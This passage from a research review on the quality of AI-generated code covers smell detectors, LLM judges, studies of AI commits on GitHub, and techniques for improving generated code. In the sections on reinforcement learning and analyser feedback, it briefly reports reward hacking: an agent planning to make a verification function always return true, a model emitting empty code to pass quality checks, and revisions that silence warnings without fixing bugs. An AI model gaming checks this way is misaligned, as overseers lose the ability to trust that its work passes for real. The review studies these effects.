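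Raw counts of findings can also mislead because one rule can dominate them. Nearly half of the findings in human Python code came from a rule against using parts of a class that its author marked as internal. Developers often use these parts deliberately. Dropping the rule would move the human code from third to second place among the four groups.

Improta and colleagues compared the complexity scores with other automatic findings, not with the work of maintaining the code, so their results don't show that complexity is harmless. Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, in which cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how clear they found it. The results on whether people understood it correctly were mixed. Longer code takes longer to read, so length may explain part of these correlations too.

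### Language models as judges

The evidence is mixed on whether model judges' grades match developers' opinions. In one 2025 study that Kadam cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. The Java correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings. An older statistical model that used no LLM reached 0.31.

In Kadam's own, more favorable check, three software engineers rated 114 pieces of generated code. Their ratings correlated at 0.67 with the grades from Claude Opus 5.5 and at 0.62 with the average rating of two earlier human raters, so the model agreed with the engineers about as well as other people did. The sample was small, and every rater was Kadam or a colleague. Still, the near-zero result for Python may not hold for current models.

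Judges can have high average agreement and still be systematically biased. In another study in Kadam's review, every judge changed its scores when researchers renamed variables or added comments, even when it had to write tests first. Other studies found that the order in which a judge sees two programs affects its choice, and that judges prefer longer explanations of code while developers prefer shorter ones.

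Spotting a specific smell is a narrower task than grading readability. *Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, three open models and four static analysis tools on 268 possible smells from 30 Java projects. The study took its correct answers from the ratings of 76 final-year computer science students, whom it calls developers. Just under half had at least a year's experience in software development. At least two students rated each possible smell from 1 to 5, and an average above 3 confirmed it.

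Souza and colleagues compare detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the best F1 of any single model or tool, and the F1 of a vote that reports a smell when at least three of six detectors do. The last column, a calculation added here, shows what a detector would score if it called every candidate a smell.

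| Smell | Confirmed | Best single detector | Vote | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data class (holds data but does little) | 17 of 29 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Large class | 20 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Long method | 25 of 30 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Intensive coupling (relies heavily on a few classes) | 19 of 30 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Dispersed coupling (relies a little on many classes) | 18 of 30 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
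| Long parameter list | 16 of 30 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Feature envy (mostly uses another class's data) | 16 of 29 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Shotgun surgery (one change requires many others) | 16 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Refused bequest (ignores what it inherits) | 10 of 30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Souza and colleagues conclude that models do well on simple smells such as large classes and long methods. The results support this for large classes and data classes, but for five of the nine smells, including long methods, flagging everything scores at least as high as the best single detector. That strategy would be useless on an ordinary project, where most methods are fine, so the high scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms developers would see.

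The published precision and recall figures for individual detectors also appear to be swapped. Recall for long methods must be a multiple of 1/25, because 25 were confirmed, but the figures labelled "precision" are the ones that fit. The study reports perfect precision for the tool Organic on long parameter lists, but Organic seems to have flagged 28 of the 30 candidates, 16 of them correctly. Swapping the two measures does not affect F1.

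### Which detector suits which defect

Kadam concludes that no single method validly measures every kind of quality and recommends combining several. At least one should not have been used to improve the code, since a program can satisfy an analyser without getting better. The table combines these recommendations with those of Souza and colleagues and the evidence above.

| Defect | Suitable detector | Main limitation |
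|---|---|---|
| Injection and unsafe file paths | Security tests, with static analysis to find places worth testing | Attacks that nobody wrote |
| Missing permission checks | Human review, and tests for each access rule | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Slow or memory-hungry code | Profiling on large inputs, with instruction counts or repeated timing because single timings are noisy | Inputs that nobody tried |
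| Resource leaks | Leak checkers, and tests that trigger errors and count open resources | Unclear ownership, and paths that no test takes |
| Unused code and oversized classes | Static analysis, or a vote of several detectors | Warnings about code that is fine |
| Misleading names and unsuitable designs | Human review, or a model judge checked against developers | Cost, and bias towards superficial features |

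The difference between injection and permission checks also appears in *QLCoder* (2025), where an AI agent writes a CodeQL query for a known vulnerability. The agent succeeded in 31 of 48 cases of unsafe file paths but in neither of the two cases of missing authorization. Two cases prove little, but the result fits how taint analysis works, because it follows dangerous flows of data and a missing authorization check may not involve one.

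Model judges cost less to run when they examine only part of the code. Souza and colleagues suggest running them on recently changed files or on candidates that a static analyser has already flagged, and giving human reviewers the cases on which several detectors agree. A model's output can also include a reason for flagging something as a smell, which helps the reviewer decide whether it is one.

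Human review remains the standard for readability and design, but reviewers also disagree. Kadam describes the agreement between the two original raters as only moderate, so one reviewer's opinion is a weak standard for judging a detector. Kadam recommends having people check a sample of the code and testing the automatic methods against their verdicts.

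## What AI-written commits leave in real repositories

A benchmark task ends when the agent submits its code, but in a real project a reviewer may still reject the change, and somebody may repair it later. Liu and colleagues traced AI-written commits through public GitHub projects to find out what remains. Their paper, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, is the source of the hysteria2 and data-formulator examples. The title refers to technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts left in a codebase cause later.

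### Finding the commits and their defects

Git stores an author name, an email address and a message with every commit, and many coding assistants leave a signature in these fields. Claude Code, for example, often adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Liu and colleagues searched GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for such signatures and found 587,118 candidate repositories. They kept projects with at least 100 stars that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and limited the study to the five assistants with more than 10,000 commits each: Claude, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Gemini. This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories.

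They then processed each commit as follows:

1. Take every source file the commit changed, as it was just before the commit and just after.
2. Run the same analysers on both versions: Pylint or ESLint for smells and errors, and Semgrep for security.
3. Pair up warnings that appear in both versions at about the same place, because inserting a line moves old warnings down the file.
4. Count an unpaired warning in the new version as introduced if it is on a line that the commit changed. Count an unpaired warning in the old version as fixed.
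5. Look for each introduced issue in the project's latest version, using the rule and the surrounding code to recognize it.

The fourth step treats additions and removals differently. If a commit deletes the only line that uses an imported library, the import becomes unused, but this does not count as a new issue because the commit did not touch the import line. But deleting a function that has issues counts as fixing all of them.

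### What the commits added and removed

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of issues | Commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 9.1% |

About 91% of the commits therefore introduced no issues that the analysers flagged, and the rest averaged 17.5 each. As in Sonar's study, smells make up a large share of the issues partly because many of the analysers' rules detect them.

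The most common issue was catch-all error handling, with 41,374 cases. Claude Code added this one to ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

A bare `except:` is even broader than `except Exception` because it also catches the error Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C to stop the program. The code also doesn't specify the file's text encoding, so on some systems Python may fail to read accented characters, and the handler would hide that failure too. A developer fixed the handler within hours, in a commit responding to comments from an automated code reviewer.

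Other issues last much longer. In December 2024, Devin added a call to `requests.get` without a timeout to a web-search tool from CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents. Such a call can hang. The commit's title mentioned only "final formatting changes", which gave reviewers little reason to look for a problem like this. The call was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version.

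The AI commits also fixed 439,817 existing smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants can tidy up simple, repetitive patterns but have more trouble with problems that require an understanding of the whole program. Code growth may also contribute, since new code tends to bring new warnings whoever writes it. Nearly 60% of the security issues came from two rules, one for file paths built with `path.join` or `path.resolve`, which are dangerous only if an outsider controls part of the path, and one for unsafe format strings.

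Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months, so most of the issues that disappeared probably did so early. Some may not have been repaired, because an issue also counts as gone if a developer deleted or rewrote the whole file. The search for AI commits covered every branch, including side versions that may never have been merged into the main project, and issues found only there would also count as gone.

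### How well the method works

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They confirmed the AI label on all 99 commits they could verify. Of 99 flagged issues, 85 were real, a precision of 85.9%. If security issues were as common in the sample of issues as in the full dataset, it contained only about five, too few to estimate how many security warnings are false.

Liu and colleagues also report a recall of 100%, but this follows from their sample, which contained only issues that an analyser had flagged. The check therefore could not reveal defects that the analysers had missed, and the true number could be much higher than 484,366.

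In the check on survival, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the 99 sampled issues had really survived, more than twice the overall rate of 22.7%. That gap is too large to be chance if the 99 were a simple random sample of all the issues. They came from commits that the researchers had already checked by hand, so a few unusual commits may have dominated the sample. Or a few commits with thousands of short-lived issues may have pulled down the overall rate. Either way, 22.7% is a poor guide to how often a typical issue survives.

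The method cannot find AI-written commits that carry no label. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and compared several kinds of evidence. In a snapshot from December 2024, they found Cursor's configuration files in 28,909 projects but no commits with its signature. In another dataset, OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests (changes proposed to a project's maintainers), but they could trace only 843 commits to it. When maintainers accept a pull request, they often combine its commits into one, which can erase the agent's name. This probably explains why Codex is not among the five assistants.

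Differences between the five assistants are hard to interpret because commits can vary greatly in size and people give the assistants different work. The share of commits with at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, while Claude had the most issues per commit (1.95) and Devin the fewest (0.89). Even one assistant's work can vary by setting. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of the commits it made directly, among those whose titles stated their purpose.

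The most serious limitation is the lack of a human comparison group. Liu and colleagues left one out because commits without an AI label may still contain AI-written code. This is a fair objection, but without such a group, readers cannot tell from the 9.1% figure whether AI commits are any worse than human ones.

### Projects before and after adopting AI

Comparing whole projects avoids having to label every commit. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, identified 806 projects (807 in the first version of the study) that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had similar histories and the same main programming language but no sign of Cursor.

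Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose an adopter's warnings rise from 100 to 150 over a year, while those of similar projects rise from 100 to 120. The adopter would probably have reached about 120 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 30 warnings, or 25% above the expected 120. The estimate is sound only if warnings in both groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor. Nobody can observe that directly, but He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before adoption.

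In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to agents that open their own pull requests. They separated projects with no earlier sign of an AI code editor from those that already used one. The table shows the average changes after adoption, and asterisks mark those that are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
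|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Analyser warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. That gain had disappeared after two months, but the warnings and complexity remained. He et al. suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less.

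Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. In a second analysis that accounted for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The 9% is the better estimate of how the code itself differed, but maintainers also inherit the extra code, so the 41.6% is closer to what they have to deal with.

Complexity also seems to slow later work. He and colleagues write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, although the coefficient in their table gives a cut of about 39%.

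A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much of the code it wrote. The adopters were mostly small projects, with a median of 51 stars and three contributors, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The results for autonomous agents are less certain. Agarwal and colleagues found that warnings and complexity already differed in some months before adoption, so the agents may not have caused the whole increase. Only 117 projects had used an AI editor before adopting an agent.

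### Direct comparisons with human code

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' changes with human ones, and their results conflict. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but the commits that altered agent-written lines were more often bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. Per line of source code, the agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep security findings as human commits, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones.

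*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) was more favorable to agents, finding at least one insecure pattern in 2.9% of their pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Most of the difference came from passwords in the source code and functions that run text as code. Maintainers later undid 6.1% of Codex's accepted changes, compared with 11.5% of human changes and 14.5% of Devin's.

Kraishan's security comparison is weaker evidence than Xia and Miller's. Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns, and fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones, so some of the gap may reflect differences between projects. Pull request size also affects the comparison. The share of pull requests with an insecure pattern was 9.5% for Claude Code, about twice the human rate, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52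 for a human's. Differences per line of code were negligible.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. However, developers undid commits by another agent, OpenHands, more often than human ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests to files that describe servers and networks. Agents' pull requests introduced what the study calls sustainability smells in 10.4% of cases, compared with 10.3% for humans'. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found no significant overall difference in smells within individual test functions.

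Some of the conflict comes from how researchers count. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), developers had modified 28.0% of agent-written lines and 34.5% of human-written lines by the end of 2025. These figures weight every pull request equally and exclude third-party and machine-generated files, which contained about a third of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. With those files included and every line weighted equally, 50.3% of human lines and 23.3% of agent lines had been modified. Much of this larger gap comes from routine replacement of files that nobody edits by hand, so it is weak evidence that human code is far less stable.

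The same research group then reran five published study designs on its own data and reported that changing a single choice altered the result of each (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference in how soon developers modified agent and human code in the same projects. But whether agent code attracted more bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while language models agreed much better (0.69 to 0.72).

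Xia and Miller also used keyword rules, with a language model for unclear cases. Their classifier's agreement with one researcher's labels was 0.94 on 100 commits, so it may not share the weakness that Rahman and colleagues found. Their security comparison does not depend on the classifier, and it adjusts for the amount of code and for differences between projects. This makes it the best evidence here that agents introduced somewhat more security weaknesses than people did, although the gap could still reflect differences in the tasks that agents received. Hidden AI use in the human group would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

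Projects vary widely around these averages. Xia and Miller found that in projects that accepted more pull requests without review, later commits changed or removed agent-written lines at a higher rate relative to human-written lines. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests accepted without review. Projects that skip reviews may also differ in other ways, so this does not establish that review would have prevented the extra work.

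## Why the defects arise and what lowers their rate

Lee and colleagues list possible causes of hallucinated code, including flawed training data, a limited view of the project and incomplete requests. They gathered the list from earlier papers and did not test it. Researchers have tested some of the proposed causes, but not others, by changing one while holding everything else fixed.

### Flawed training code

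Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, directly tested how low-quality training code affects a model's output. They collected 4.4 million Python functions from public projects and checked them with the analyser Semgrep. It flagged 4.98% for at least one quality problem and found syntax errors in another 0.84%. They trained one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on all the functions and a second copy on only the clean ones. Each copy then generated functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

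Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The two copies solved 51% and 50% of the HumanEval problems, so the cleaning had little or no effect on correctness. The published shares imply that maintainability findings fell by about 71%, but security findings by only about 45%.

Imitation of flawed examples does not explain all of the first copy's mistakes. The copy often left out the parentheses that call a method and wrote `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing, though both mistakes were rare in the training functions.

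Improta and colleagues used the same Semgrep rules to clean the data and to measure the result, so the experiment shows that the model learned to avoid what Semgrep flags, but not whether its code improved in ways that Semgrep can't detect. Both copies of the model had already learned from a much larger collection of code, which the researchers could not clean.

There is less evidence for other quality problems. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and counted 101 reported links between a flaw in training data and a flaw in generated code, 61 of which concern correctness. Only one links poorly maintainable training code to smells in the output, and the paper reporting it proposed the link as an explanation without testing it. The review counts the Semgrep experiment under correctness, so the evidence on maintainability is slightly better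 than this count suggests. On efficiency, the paper that introduced the Mercury benchmark found that training models to prefer fast solutions over slow ones helped larger models more consistently than smaller ones.

### Requirements the request leaves out

The best test of this cause is the one-sentence security reminder in LSCBench, which raised the joint scores of three of the four models by more than two thirds. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, also lists prompt design, task specification and the developer's expertise among the main influences on quality.

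Stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it. Kadam cites a benchmark in which almost all models scored near zero when a request combined five requirements and the code also had to be correct. In other studies, newer security prompts changed which weaknesses appeared without reducing them overall, and requests to save energy had no consistent effect across six models.

### A limited view of the project

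A model that can't see a project's existing functions can't reuse them. In one experiment that Kadam cites, GPT-3.5 reused none of a project's own functions and wrote redundant new ones unless it received code retrieved from the repository. Extra context can also make code worse. In a different benchmark, models copied functions from the context they received and made their programs more complicated than necessary.

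Coding agents can search a whole project, so the first problem should be less serious for them, but access alone does not prevent duplication. In SlopCodeBench, the share of duplicated code roughly doubled even though the agents had all the files they had written earlier.

### Training that rewards passing tests

After learning from existing code, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the reward for code typically depends only on whether the program passes every test.

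This training does not necessarily make code worse, because a reward that ignores quality might leave quality unchanged. Kadam found no study that measured the effect, so this cause remains a conjecture. There is related evidence that models learn to exploit tests. During one training run at a leading lab, an agent planned to make a verification function always return true.

In an experiment from the same review, a model rewarded only on quality checks learned to write empty code or nothing but comments, which left no defects for the checks to detect. The reinforcement-learning methods that avoided this problem rewarded correctness as well as quality.

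### Imitation of surrounding code

The 2021 Copilot study found that one unsafe query in a file makes another more likely. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also happens with current agents, which choose for themselves what to read. They gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

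In the first experiment, three agents each built the server side of 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks per agent. The repository started either empty or with up to five finished applications that the new one did not need. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application.

Compared with an empty repository, insecure neighbors lowered the joint score by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. With 288 attempts per agent in each condition, a drop of three or four points could easily be chance for any single agent, but the score fell for all three. When the neighbors' flaws were of kinds that could not occur in the new application, the changes were small and inconsistent. This supports the idea that agents copy particular patterns rather than becoming generally careless around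 bad code.

The second experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. The researchers deleted the code at each place, described what it should do and asked five agents to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. An answer succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original error no longer did.

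Here the gap averaged 35.4 points and ranged from 25 to 49 across the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. The effect is probably larger than in the first experiment because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task.

Instructions changed the size of the gap but did not close it:

| Instruction added to the task | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
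|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| A warning not to copy bugs, or a general security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

In the web experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code. Agents apparently relied less on existing code in general, rather than picking out the safe parts.

Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about their vulnerable answers. When asked to review the code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written it that way, they cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of how it made its choice, but these explanations agree with the controlled comparison. The agents seldom mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its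 final messages and GPT-6 Astra in none.

These results make imitation the best-supported cause, at least for security. The researchers selected tasks with closely similar code elsewhere in the project, so the 35-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary work. The C and C++ tasks also had no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that each copied flaw could itself be copied later, but they tested only one round of copying.

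### What 628 studies measured

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. The techniques improved the quality they targeted in 561 of 737 reported results, or 76%.

Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality dimension other than their target. For most techniques that make code safer, for example, nobody knows whether they also make it slower or harder to read. More than a quarter of the results omit the effect on correctness.

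Some studies report large effects. In one, GPT-4o revised its code over ten rounds using warnings from Bandit and Pylint, and a revision was kept only if it did no worse on the tests and the warnings. The share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that worked rose from 37% to 47%. Vague feedback can make code less secure. When researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o to improve ten secure programs, critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

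Kadam is the review's only author and discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 screened the records, judged most of the full texts and extracted the results. Kadam then reviewed its decisions. A colleague checked samples and agreed with the model on 91% of the first-stage screening decisions but only 79% of the directions of effect. Kadam estimates that if the model's errors on direction were as frequent as those disagreements, the true value of the 76% figure could be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

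### Best-of-n sampling

Many of these techniques call the model several times, while the study's baseline calls it once. That comparison is unfair because extra calls help even without the technique. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n programs independently, and a ranking rule keeps the best one. Suppose a model writes a clean, working program 40% of the time and the rule always picks one if it exists. With four attempts, the chance of getting a clean, working program is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. A technique that reaches 70% with four calls would beat the single-call baseline but do worse than best-of-n sampling with the same number of calls.

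Kadam therefore re-ran ten techniques, including best-of-n, on four models (Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4), giving each technique the same number of calls. The ranking rule discarded programs that failed the example tests in the prompt, then preferred those with the fewest warnings from three analysers, weighted by importance.

Selecting code by its warnings yields code with few warnings, so the fairest comparison uses measures that play no part in the selection: cognitive complexity, a model judge's score, and the security benchmarks CWEval and BaxBench. Four measures on four models make 16 comparisons per technique. The table shows the results at four calls per program, counting only differences larger than the margin of error.

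| Technique | Better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for quality in the prompt | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Planning before coding | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Criticizing and revising its own code | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Adding a reviewer role | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieving style guides and secure examples | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Feedback from analysers | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Quality prompts, plans and retrieved examples need only one call, so Kadam also drew and ranked four programs when testing these techniques. They still rarely did better than sampling alone. Kadam could test three kinds of additional training only on the Gemma models, and these mostly made no clear difference on these measures.

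With best-of-n on both Gemma models, the chosen programs passed fewer of HumanEval+'s hidden tests as the number of samples grew. The ranking rule checks correctness only against the example tests, so more samples give it more chances to pick a program that looks clean but is wrong.

### Fewer warnings but not better code

Feedback from analysers had by far the largest effect on the number of issues those analysers reported. The model receives up to three of their warnings per round and revises its program. The next table shows maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and the judge's score on a scale of 1 to 5.

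| Model | Issues: one attempt | Best-of-4 | Analyser feedback | Judge: one attempt | Best-of-4 | Analyser feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

Analyser feedback left about half as many issues as best-of-4, but the judge rated its code lower than best-of-4's on all four models. The judge still rated it higher than code from a single attempt on three of the four. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was one of the models tested, but a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also preferred best-of-4 on three models and found no clear difference on the fourth.

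Security followed the same pattern. With best-of-4, 31% of Claude Opus 5.5's programs had a flagged security issue, compared with 14% with analyser feedback. Its scores on the two benchmarks that run security tests were nearly the same with both methods.

A revision can remove an analyser's warning without fixing the code. Pylint warns about unused variables but by default ignores names that start with an underscore, so renaming `total` to `_total` removes the warning and leaves the useless line in place. Kadam cites a study in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, and another in which nearly empty output received a perfect maintainability score. A check that was not used in the revision can reveal such problems, but the analyser that guided it can only show that its own warnings are gone.

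The feedback may also reduce correctness. On HumanEval+, it lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 9.9 points compared with a single attempt, even though each revision had to pass the example tests. Scores did not fall comparably on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. The HumanEval+ drop may have occurred because the models had memorized some of the solutions, or because a model that already scores 96% has little room to improve.

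### Sixty-six techniques on one model

In a broader comparison, Kadam ran 66 techniques from the review on Gemma 4 31B, choosing the most cited and those with the largest recently reported gains. By simple averages, 51 improved on a single attempt on every measure of their target. Compared with best-of-n using about four calls, only CodeChain was clearly better on its main target measure, while 22 techniques were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. CodeChain's advantage is doubtful, because chance would produce about two clear wins in 66 comparisons.

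This comparison put techniques that use little compute at inference at a disadvantage. Most of the training methods used one call per program at inference, and the typical prompting method used about two. Kadam also compared each family of techniques with a best-of-n run that used similar compute, but the number of techniques that came out ahead on every target measure, counting even small differences, rose only from 16 to 19.

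The security techniques were better at reducing warnings than at producing secure programs. A rule-based detector flagged fewer problems with 23 of the 29 techniques than with best-of-n, but only six beat best-of-n on CWEval's joint score for functionality and security. These results all come from one medium-sized model writing mostly short programs, and they may not apply to agents working on large projects.

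### Whether stronger models write better code

Kadam also tested thirteen current models without any special technique and measured their capability by their scores in recent programming contests. The table shows how closely each quality measure followed the contest scores.

| Quality measure | Correlation with contest score |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
| Judge's score | 0.90 |
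| CWEval (working and secure) | 0.95 |
| BaxBench (working and secure) | 0.97 |
| EvalPerf (efficiency by instruction count) | 0.22 |
| Mercury (efficiency by running time) | 0.15 |

Stronger models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. The three weakest models solved 22% to 28% of the contest problems and the other ten solved 41% to 70%, so part of the correlation comes from the gap between these two groups. The correlation is a poor guide to choosing between two models with similar scores.

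Sonar's 2025 study of five older models found no direct link between test performance and code quality. It disagrees with Kadam partly because of how issues are counted, since Sonar's models with higher test scores also had fewer issues per 1,000 lines, the measure Kadam used. But line counts can't explain the whole result, because the two security benchmarks don't depend on them.

The efficiency finding applies to code that models write when nobody asks for speed. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, where speed is the goal, models' scores correlated strongly with their general ability to work on repositories (0.95 and 0.98).
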